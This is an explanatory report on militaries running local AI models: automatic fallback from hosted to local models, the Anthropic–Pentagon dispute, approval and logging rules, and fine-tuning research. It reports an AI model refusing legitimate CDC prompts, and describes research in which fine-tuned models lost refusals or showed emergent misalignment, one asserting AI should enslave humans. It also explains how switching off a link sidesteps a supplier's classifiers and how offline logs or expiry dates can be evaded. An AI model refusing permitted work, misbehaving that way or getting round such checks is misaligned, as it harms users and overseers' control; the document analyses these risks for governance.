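Legion Intelligence, an American company that sells AI agents to the military, combines hosted and open models in Centurion III, an AI system about the size of a laptop. It presented the system at a special operations trade show in Tampa in May 2026. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026), Centurion III uses GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro while connected and switches automatically to a local model when the link degrades. The local models include Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and gpt-oss-20b. Legion Intelligence says it has demonstrated the system at an Intel event, running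 a local model while disconnected.

Suppose an intelligence officer asks an agent on this machine for a briefing about a port. The EdgeRunner team estimated that a task like this takes 15 model calls. If the link drops after the eighth call, gpt-oss-20b on the officer's desk takes over from GPT-5.5 in a data centre and handles the remaining seven.

From the ninth call on, OpenAI's classifiers no longer check the prompts or the answers. The hosting company records nothing and cannot suspend the account in response to what the officer asks next. Because GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-20b went through different safety training, the local model may answer a request that the hosted one would have declined, or the reverse. The local model also has to continue from a stronger model's notes, which it may misinterpret. An officer who is not told of the switch may trust the second half of the briefing as much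 as the first.

Which safeguards are lost depends on how the hosted model was called. OpenAI's agreement with the Department applies to classified systems, and an unclassified call to GPT-5.5 could go through another cloud under different terms.

Legion's own controls are meant to stay in place. In Intelligence Community News' *Legion Intelligence unveils Mission Packs* (2026), Legion's chief executive, Ben Van Roo, says that Centurion has "governance built in so human authority remains intact". In *Legion Command Vessel Experience at SOF Week 2026* (2026), the reseller Carahsoft advertises the same governance on the disconnected device as on the connected platform. Both are sales claims, and even if they are accurate, these controls serve a different purpose from a supplier's safety stack. They might stop an agent from opening a file or sending an order without permission, but they don't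 let anyone outside the military see the work.

Automatic switching also lets whoever controls the link decide which safeguards apply. An enemy with a jammer can remove the supplier's classifiers in the middle of a task. An officer who gets a refusal from GPT-5.5 could do the same by switching off the radio and asking the local model instead. Legion could reduce this risk by having the local model refuse requests that GPT-5.5 has already refused, or by allowing it a shorter list of tasks, but the unit would then get less help when its link failed.

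### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Department's most serious dispute with a supplier concerns Claude Gov, a model that Anthropic cannot access or change once it is in use. According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Department told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

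Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the Defense Department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems. OpenAI reached its agreement with the Department the same day.

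OpenAI's agreement gives it far more technical control than Anthropic had, because OpenAI can filter the Department's prompts and update the filters, while Anthropic had only written restrictions. But OpenAI accepted the words "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused them, which suggests that the Department cared more about who sets the terms than about who runs the servers.

But the Department's official reasons were partly technical. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic had access to the model after delivery. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

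A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in a separate case about a designation under another law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent work the Department considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

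On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the Department may exclude Anthropic's products from its work.

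Lin considered what Anthropic could do to a copy the Department already had, which was nothing. The appeals court also considered Anthropic's control over the model during training, before delivery. Every developer has that kind of control, including one that publishes its weights. Fortune (2026) reports that at a hearing in July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them. A military that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it but, if the lawyers are right, can't fully check what the original training left behind.

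### What a licence can still do

A company that publishes weights attaches a licence that lets anyone who downloads the weights copy, run and alter them without negotiating individually, sometimes under conditions such as the usage policy for gpt-oss. A user who breaks those conditions may lose the legal right to use the model, but the file keeps working.

To enforce a licence, the company must learn of the breach, work out who is responsible and find a court that can make them stop. This is difficult to do against armed forces. ChatBIT, the intelligence tool that Chinese military-linked researchers built on Meta's Llama 13B, is known abroad because its developers wrote about it. If they had not, Meta would probably never have found out. Even if Meta sued and won, an American court could not remove the model from a computer in a Chinese military institute.

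American forces use the same family of models. Legion Intelligence says it deploys Llama for US Special Operations Command, on the command's premises and in austere locations. Meta's weights have therefore reached military users in two rival countries, and Meta can't switch off the copies in either.

Licences have more force against companies that need the supplier's goodwill. Legion depends on access to GPT-5.5 for the connected half of Centurion III, so OpenAI could threaten to withdraw that access if Legion broke the terms for gpt-oss. A company that uses only downloaded models has much less to lose.

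Anthropic's contract had a similar weakness, since the company had no technical means to enforce it and couldn't directly see what the Department did. But Anthropic knew its customer, which wanted the next version, and could object in a meeting before the work went ahead. A company that publishes its weights often doesn't know who its military users are.

### An outside check or a private veto

The case for supplier control is that a company outside the chain of command may object to something that everyone inside it has approved. OpenAI argues that hosting lets it "independently verify" that the Department stays within the agreed limits. A military that runs gpt-oss on its own laptops loses that check. Former national security officials, including the former CIA director Leon Panetta, have also supported Anthropic's restrictions. They urged the appeals court to rehear the company's case,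 arguing that its position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

A supplier is an imperfect inspector, though. It earns money from the customer it is supposed to watch, and voters can't remove its executives. Its staff see prompts and answers but may know little about the operation behind them. The company also writes its own standards and can relax them when a contract is at stake.

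The Department's objection is strongest when the supplier would have a say during an operation. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had described such an arrangement at a meeting in December 2025, in which the Department would have had to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. A commander under attack can't reasonably wait for a software company's approval. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, and Amodei said the company had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

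A supplier's safeguards can also block legitimate work by accident. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California saw no sign of malice. Waiting for such a fix would be harder for a medic than for an agency's office staff.

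CSIS also argues that having an open alternative strengthens the Pentagon's bargaining position, even if it ends up buying a closed model. Training a large model costs so much that a few companies may come to dominate the market, which would leave the Pentagon in a weak position to negotiate. Open models could also simplify security approval. With a closed model, the military may have to certify both the contractor that builds the application and the company that owns the model, whereas a contractor can run an open model in isolation without involving the original developer. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and recommends measuring the effect on costs.

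The removal of Claude suggests how hard it is to leave a supplier. On 5 March 2026 the Department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days, until the beginning of September, to take Anthropic's products off their systems. On 11 September the Department was still only "poised" to finish moving its classified work by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin had temporarily blocked the designation earlier in the year, which may explain part of the delay. With open weights, the Department would still have had to test any new model, but it could have kept the old one running for as long as it liked.

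Besides using open weights, a military can reduce its dependence on a single supplier by keeping several models available. US Cyber Command is building infrastructure that lets its operators switch between models, possibly including foreign ones, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). This would help if one company raised its prices or withdrew, but less if several companies refused the same use, and OpenAI says other leading laboratories generally share its three rules. It also wouldn't help a patrol that has lost its connection, because the patrol couldn't reach any hosted model.

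Start-ups run or financed by veterans now sell independence from the large laboratories as "sovereign" AI, according to a newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). Their customers may come to depend on a contractor instead, because a unit that can't retrain or test a model itself needs one for updates and repairs. The contractor still can't turn off the copy it has delivered.

A military that keeps its models on its own hardware could still let inspectors from outside the chain of command read its records. The inspectors could not stop an operation, so commanders would not face a private veto. A supplier that hosts a model gets some of this access because it has to process the prompts, but when the model runs locally, outsiders can see the records only if the military keeps them and chooses to share them.

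## How a military can approve, test and record the use of local models

When no supplier can monitor a model, the force that runs it has to decide who may change it, who tests the changes and what records to keep. Military approval rules generally depend on soldiers receiving the system that the testers examined, but a unit that fine-tunes its copy after the test is running an untested model.

### Which rules apply

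The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and any system that isn't a weapon. A language model on a laptop that answers a mechanic's question about brakes is therefore outside the directive, and one that drafts a supply plan probably is too.

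The boundary is less clear for targeting. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank them. A language model that did any of these jobs inside a weapon system would come under the directive. If an officer read the same ranking on a separate laptop and passed it to a gun crew, the Department could argue that the laptop was not part of the weapon.

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't either. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes revised targeting doctrine that foresees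 "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

These rules are changing. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and calls for adapting commercial and open-source AI to military use. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked what would reduce the risks if a quick revision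 compressed testing. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so it is worth checking whether the Pentagon has replaced the directive's January 2023 text before relying on it.

Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. It says the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like. As of October, Congress had not settled the final act, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

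Britain's main policy, JSP 936, is much broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers weapons, decision-support tools, logistics planning and language models used in personnel work. It excludes common office tools where the risk is low. A model that a contractor has trained on army manuals would normally be covered, because the ministry would be buying it for a specific defence need. The policy is due for review at least every two years, so the current version is due for review by November 2026. Members of an ethics panel asked for updated policy wording to address agents and cyber risks, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

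New weapons also need a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. Britain is a member and the United States is not, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the Department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. An assistant that reads manuals needs neither review. A planning model is harder to classify, because a state could regard the model's way of choosing targets as a method of warfare.

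### Choosing the base model and the training data

An approver first has to know what the base model is. Under JSP 936, the official who owns the risk must have access to a model's assumptions, known errors and weaknesses before anyone reuses or retrains it. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss supplies some of this information. But the British policy also requires the ministry to assure and document where all the training data came from. Developers who publish weights often withhold their training data, and the ministry's staff cannot make up for that missing information, however careful they are.

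A team that can't meet one of the policy's requirements may adapt it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. If Britain further trains a model from abroad, a Responsible AI Senior Officer must also be satisfied that the model meets the ministry's ethical policy. Each major defence organisation must appoint one of these officers. In its cover note, the ministry calls the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state", so some projects presumably still fall short of it.

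A unit knows much more about the data it adds itself. JSP 936 requires a record of this data from collection until the model takes it in, and the same version control for the data as for the model. A model trained on classified data must have at least the same classification as the data, and may need a higher one because many harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. Under that rule, an adapter trained on secret messages can't go on a laptop cleared only for unclassified work.

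A recent Pentagon instruction requires similar records for AI that helps to write software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that it took effect on 8 September. Software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also bars developers from putting non-public information into a generative AI tool unless the tool is on the Department's own systems and approved for its staff. A local model on an official laptop could qualify, but a copy that a soldier downloaded at home would not. The instruction doesn't create a general approval process for models issued to troops, but the Department could use the same kind of record for them.

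### How much retraining calls for a new test

Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. After the first operational test, "any further changes" need "appropriate" testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive sets no minimum number of training examples or altered weights for this requirement to apply.

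Three senior officials normally have to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, though semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems are exempt. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" and so fall outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, but the waiver clause does not mention testing later changes.

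JSP 936 is clearer about retraining. After any update, such as one with new training data, testers must check both old and new behaviour. Repeating old tests, known as regression testing, matters for language models because a model can lose an old skill while learning a new one. Even one new training example technically requires a test, although the amount of testing can depend on the risk.

The British policy also requires testers to analyse any differences between the test system and the one in service, including different computing hardware. For a language model that runs on a laptop, the safest course is to test the final compressed file on the laptop itself.

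A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems takes the opposite approach. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This rule makes sense for a radar with a new mounting bracket, but it is harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In the EdgeRunner experiments, a tenfold difference in one training setting separated a usable model from a poor one. Reviewers would therefore have to test a fine-tuned model to know whether the change had created new risk.

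A practical answer is to give every new version a short screening test and reserve the full test for versions that exceed a limit set in advance. The screening test still has to be large enough. If an update makes the model fail in a share p of cases, the chance that n representative questions reveal no failure is:

chance of missing the fault = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 percent of answers, a test of 50 questions has a 61 percent chance of missing it, and a test of 300 questions has a 5 percent chance. If the fault affects one answer in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 questions to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 percent. These figures assume that the test questions resemble what soldiers will actually ask, which testers can't be sure of before the model is in use.

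| Rule | Model that answers questions | Model that helps to plan | Model in a weapon | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Only as part of a weapon | Yes | Any change for testing, a substantial one for senior review |
| US counter-drone memo | No | Only as part of a counter-drone system | Counter-drone systems only | A material change that creates new risk |
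| UK JSP 936 | Yes, except low-risk office tools | Yes | Yes | Any update |
| Article 36 review | No | Possibly | Yes | A new weapon, means or method of warfare |

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that US defence projects write down specific claims about a system and attach the evidence for each, such as test reports and records of training data. A unit might claim that its adapter has not made the model worse at medical questions, and attach scores from before and after training. The framework also includes a phase for maintaining assurance after fielding. When the unit trains again, the old scores no longer support the claim, and anyone reading the file can see that new scores are missing.

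### From approval to the laptop

A model that passes its tests still needs permission to run on a military network. The decision to grant it rests mainly on the cybersecurity of the program and the machine, but a secure program can still give bad medical advice. An approval form should therefore name the permitted tasks as well as the permitted network.

The British policy sets the level of approval according to the risk that remains after safeguards. Critical and severe risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, while moderate and minor ones stay within the organisation concerned, which may delegate them further. When a model moves from its developers to its users, the officer responsible in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. A battalion that retrains the model is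 both developer and user, so there is no handover to provide a second check of the risk.

Everyone in the chain also needs to know which version of a model they are discussing. A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file of any size, can identify it. The common SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. An approving office can therefore publish a list of hashes, and the laptop can hash its own model file and check the result against the list without a connection.

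Someone who can replace both the model and the list can make them match, so the office should give the list a digital signature that the laptop can check but not forge. The program that makes the comparison also has to be genuine, and checking that is a task for hardware attestation.

Two laptops with identical weights can behave differently if one has different standing instructions, an older manual for retrieval or a lower reasoning setting, so a hash of the weights is not enough to identify the approved version. The approval record should list the hashes of the base model, adapter, instructions and software, along with the permitted settings. Retrieval documents change too often for central approval, but the laptop can record which edition it used. These checks can show only that a laptop is running the tested version, which may still be unsafe.

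### Recording what happens without a link

The software running a local model can keep a full log of its use. Each entry should contain the time, user, model version, question, any retrieved passages, answer and, for an agent, every command the software carried out. Investigators who also have the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) may be able to reproduce an answer, though differences in hardware can still change it.

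Such a log needs little space. In the EdgeRunner estimate, a unit asks 25 questions and runs 25 agent tasks a day. At roughly four characters per token, an average question and its answer take up about 54 kilobytes, so a day's questions come to 1.35 megabytes, which would upload in 11 seconds over a one-megabit-per-second link. The agent tasks would add about 65 megabytes and take nearly nine minutes. A unit with only brief radio contact could send the question records first and deliver the agent records later on a disk.

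Nobody outside can watch the log while the laptop is offline, so whoever holds the machine might alter it. One safeguard is to link the entries:

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function, and each new hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it. If someone deletes or rewrites an entry, every later hash fails to match. A person with full control of the laptop could still recompute the whole chain, so the unit needs to send the latest hash elsewhere from time to time. The hash is only 32 bytes, so it can be sent even over a very slow radio link. After that, nobody can change the earlier entries unnoticed. Entries recorded after the last message remain unprotected, and a soldier who asks the question on another machine leaves no entry.

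An enemy who captures the log can learn what the unit wanted to know. To prevent this, the laptop can encrypt each entry with a key that can't decrypt it, while headquarters keeps the decryption key. But then the commander on the spot can't read the log either.

JSP 936 requires staff to label documents and images made with AI and to monitor performance at a suitable rate. It recommends, but does not require, that an expert check any output that supports an important or risky decision. Labels travel with the document, so they still work when a unit loses its connection, but central monitoring does not. At 25 questions a day, a single unit would see a fault that affects one answer in a thousand about once every 40 days, while the same fault might become obvious to an office that reads the logs of forty units.

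Withdrawing a model is the hardest step to do offline. Under the British policy, staff must withdraw an operational system if its behaviour goes outside acceptable bounds. American ethical principles, reproduced in Directive 3000.09, call for the ability to deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour. Soldiers can shut down a laptop, but headquarters can't tell them to do so while the link is down.

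An expiry date limits how long a faulty version can stay in service. If approval lasts 30 days, a disconnected unit should stop relying on the model within 30 days even if the recall order never arrives. But the user may be able to get around the date by setting the laptop's clock back or running the weights in another program. A strict cut-off could also remove the tool during a siege, when the unit can't get a replacement. A gentler rule would let an expired model keep looking up passages in manuals but not issue commands as an agent. The counter-drone memo already allows interim, conditional and time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

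Vendors offer parts of this system, such as the log export in EdgeRunner AI's program and the stored detections on Scaleout's nodes. Legion Intelligence sells Mission Packs, which Military Embedded Systems describes as packages of agents for specific roles. A package limited to one role should be easier to test than a general assistant. These descriptions of the products come from the sellers, and they don't report an independent test of the records. In a useful test, an outsider would cut the power in the middle of an answer, set back the clock and delete some entries, then check what the log still showed.

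### A hypothetical case with forty units

If an army approves one base model and lets forty units train their own adapters, and each unit updates its adapter three times, there will be four versions per unit, or 160 in all. Testers will have 161 versions to examine if they include the base model on its own.

The number grows if headquarters also updates the base three times. A laptop that misses one delivery might combine a new adapter with an old base, and the software may load the pair without an error if their dimensions match. With four bases and four adapters, each unit has 16 possible combinations, and the army has 640. The army can avoid most of these by approving specific pairs and having laptops reject all others.

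Suppose the army keeps one base model and gives each of its 160 adapters a 1,000-question test. At the 11 seconds per question estimated earlier for an RTX 5090, each test takes about three hours, and all 160 take 20 days on a single card. A small cluster could finish them in a weekend. If a specialist also spends two minutes reading each of 100 answers per adapter, the reading takes 533 hours, or more than 13 working weeks for one person. Staff time is therefore a tighter constraint than computing time. Even a good test creates extra work at this scale, because a pass mark that wrongly fails 5 percent of sound models would reject about eight of them.

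Under central approval, every unit's adapter goes through the same test, specialists interpret the results, and one office keeps the list of valid versions. The office can also notice when several adapters have the same fault. But units have to wait for approval, and a disconnected unit can't submit its adapter. The specialists also may not know the local abbreviations that the adapter was meant to handle.

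Under delegated approval, each unit tests its own work. Reading the answers for four versions takes about 13 hours, and the unit knows better than anyone what its soldiers ask. But the same few people may write the training examples, train the adapter and judge the result. JSP 936 calls for an independent team to verify the model on separate data, and most battalions would struggle to provide one. A MacBook Air would need 40 hours to run the 1,000 questions, so a unit in a hurry has a strong incentive to shorten the test.

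Small changes can also add up. If each unit compares a new adapter only with the previous one and accepts a loss of two percentage points, three updates can lower performance by six points even if each one passes its test. Comparing every version with the one that headquarters originally approved avoids this. Directive 3000.09 likewise uses the previously approved weapon as the baseline for a modified one.

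The best arrangement is probably to split approval between headquarters and units. Headquarters would choose the base model, the training program and the permitted settings, and would supply a fixed regression test that runs on the unit's own machine. The unit would add test questions about its local material and could approve the result for low-risk work, such as formatting reports. It would send the adapter and test scores to headquarters when a link became available. A version meant to give medical advice, control other software or send output to a weapon would need central approval before use. This fits the British system of referring higher risks upwards and clearly limits what units can approve. The army would still have to trust unsupervised units to respect that limit.

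A military could also consider replacing its forty adapters with a single shared one. With three updates, specialists would have four versions to test, and each unit could keep its abbreviations in a document for retrieval. The units would lose some performance on local tasks, but the specialists could examine each version far more carefully.

### Whether local control strengthens command responsibility

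The argument for local control is that a commander can answer for a tool only if nobody else can change it. A hosted model may behave differently after its supplier updates it. With a local model, a commander can know which version the troops have, decide what they use it for and withdraw it. The Pacific command's task lists would put some of those choices in writing, and Bala Selvam intends to write down processes and business rules for "every bit of our work", according to Defense One.

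Directive 3000.09 requires senior regional commanders to use weapons in line with their design, testing and approval, and to ensure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without specific approval. So a commander who lets a unit retrain a weapon's model can't simply blame the developer for the results.

Critics can reply that local training adds people to the chain of responsibility. Suppose a model gives a wrong drug dose. OpenAI trained the base model, a contractor fine-tuned it on manuals, a sergeant wrote the new examples, a technician ran the training, and a captain approved the result before moving to another post. Each may have acted reasonably on the information available. JSP 936 is designed to spread responsibility in this way. It makes humans accountable for the use of AI, but does not hold the operator or the person formally in charge of safety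 solely responsible. It also requires the organisation to name those responsible for each contribution, including the correctness of training data.

This division of duties works only if units record the names of those responsible before an incident. The Cove, an Australian Army professional site, compares several allies' public policies on AI targeting and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet include them. Units that write their own procedures will probably assign the same duties to different people, which makes it harder for investigators to compare incidents.

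Local control can strengthen responsibility if the commander receives the test results, understands the permitted tasks and has enough time to reject a bad version. Many battalion commanders would lack all three. They would then be blamed for a technical decision that they couldn't judge without specialists, who would be elsewhere.

Someone outside the unit should decide how long to keep a model's logs. Under the law of war, commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A log of a model's warnings and mistakes is evidence of what a commander could have known, so an officer who worries about a later inquiry may prefer a short log.

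## What fine-tuning does to a model's safety behaviour

A unit that retrains or compresses its model can make two opposite errors more common. The model may refuse a lawful question, such as a medic's question about how a nerve agent affects breathing. Or it may comply with an unlawful or dangerous request, such as one for a plan to attack a field hospital. Testers need a separate set of prompts for each error:

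false refusal rate = lawful questions refused ÷ lawful questions asked

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests made

A low rate of harmful compliance means little without the rate of false refusals (refusals of lawful questions), and vice versa, because a model can get a perfect score on the first by refusing everything and on the second by answering everything. Most experiments on civilian models measure harmful compliance, while EdgeRunner AI has measured false refusals.

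### Why refusals are easy to disturb

Fine-tuning optimises only the loss on the training answers. If the training set contains only questions about brakes and their correct answers, no example rewards the model for refusing to help with a crime. The weights behind its refusals can change as a side effect while the loss keeps falling. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggest two reasons for this. The model may forget its safety training as it learns the new material. Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict, so a dataset in which the assistant always helps may push the model towards helping with every request.

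*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single pattern in the model's internal activity. Opening words such as "I can't" or "Certainly" usually determine whether the model refuses or helps, so a small change in their probabilities can reverse the whole answer.

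Training is only one possible cause of weakened safety behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists other possible causes, including quantisation, random changes to the weights and hardware faults. Most models on field laptops have been quantised, and some have also been trained further.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

In the best-known early experiment, from 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They tested the fine-tuned models with 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it respond to nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples without openly harmful content had a similar effect, so a filter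 that looks for harmful training text would have missed them.

The same team also trained both models on ordinary datasets of everyday instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. This weakened refusals too, though less. The result matters more to a unit with no bad intentions, because it would see nothing in the data to suggest a risk. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are long out of date, but the effect has turned up in newer models.

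*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after adapter training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful data. Even a small adapter can evidently weaken a model's refusals.

The choice of harmless data makes a large difference. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that, in three models that accept sound as input, harmful compliance rose from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent after training on harmless recordings selected by a proximity filter. That is the worst case, and randomly chosen recordings may do far less damage. But military text isn't a random sample either. A demolition manual is much closer than a maths problem to the subjects that safety training covers. If that closeness causes the damage, the results for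 mathematics understate the risk from military data.

Researchers have tried to prevent the loss of safety or repair it afterwards. RefusalGuard tries to preserve the internal pattern behind refusals during training. On the mathematics data, it kept far more of the model's safety than ordinary adapter training, with competitive task accuracy. The developers ran this comparison themselves, on fairly small models.

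*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the pattern behind refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned one. A unit could do this without a network connection, because it can keep both sets of weights. The method is meant to leave answers to harmless prompts unchanged. But a soldier's lawful questions often resemble harmful ones, so a repaired model that passes a test on everyday prompts could still refuse more of these lawful questions than it did before the repair.

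Another approach is to train the model again on harmless examples. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), this only partly reversed the damage from an earlier adapter. In one published example, the misalignment score given by a judge fell from 95 to 55, but the answer still contained stereotypes.

A unit that wants to check its own adapter could borrow a test design from *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026). The researchers trained adapters for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics examples, then measured refusals on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. They repeated the training with five random samples, which helps to separate a real effect from one caused by the choice of sample. The harmless prompts would also show whether a repair makes the model refuse too much.

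### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers that nobody asked for. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80 percent of new tasks, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and in some cases asserted that AI should enslave humans.

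The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. For a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, about 50 percent were misaligned. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

Training on secure code did not cause this broader misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for flawed code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content. If they are right, violent subject matter need not be a problem in itself. In examples based on a manual on ambushes, the assistant would openly give a soldier what he asked for, whereas in the coding examples it gave flawed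 code to a user who trusted it, without disclosing the flaw. Confirming this would require testing a model trained on military data.

A refusal test can miss emergent misalignment. The models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly but usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to accept harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehaviour.

The effect is not limited to large hosted models. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker recent models, but they cite other groups that produced it in chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, even with a minimal adapter. One group trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations, and up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned. Another group found the effect after training on bad advice about health or car maintenance, both subjects that a military assistant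 covers.

Most of these datasets contained only bad answers. When one group mixed insecure code with good examples, at least 75 percent of the examples had to be insecure before emergent misalignment appeared. On that evidence, a few misread tables among EdgeRunner AI's 1.6 million training records would probably not cause emergent misalignment, though the model could still learn wrong facts from them.

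Misaligned answers also became more common when the question's format resembled the training data, or when the researchers asked the model trained on insecure code to reply in JSON or as Python text. An adapter trained on a unit's report format could therefore seem safe in ordinary chat but produce misaligned reports. The same concern applies to Fury, Scout AI's vehicle-control system, which sends its commands in JSON. Testers should put some questions in the format the unit uses.

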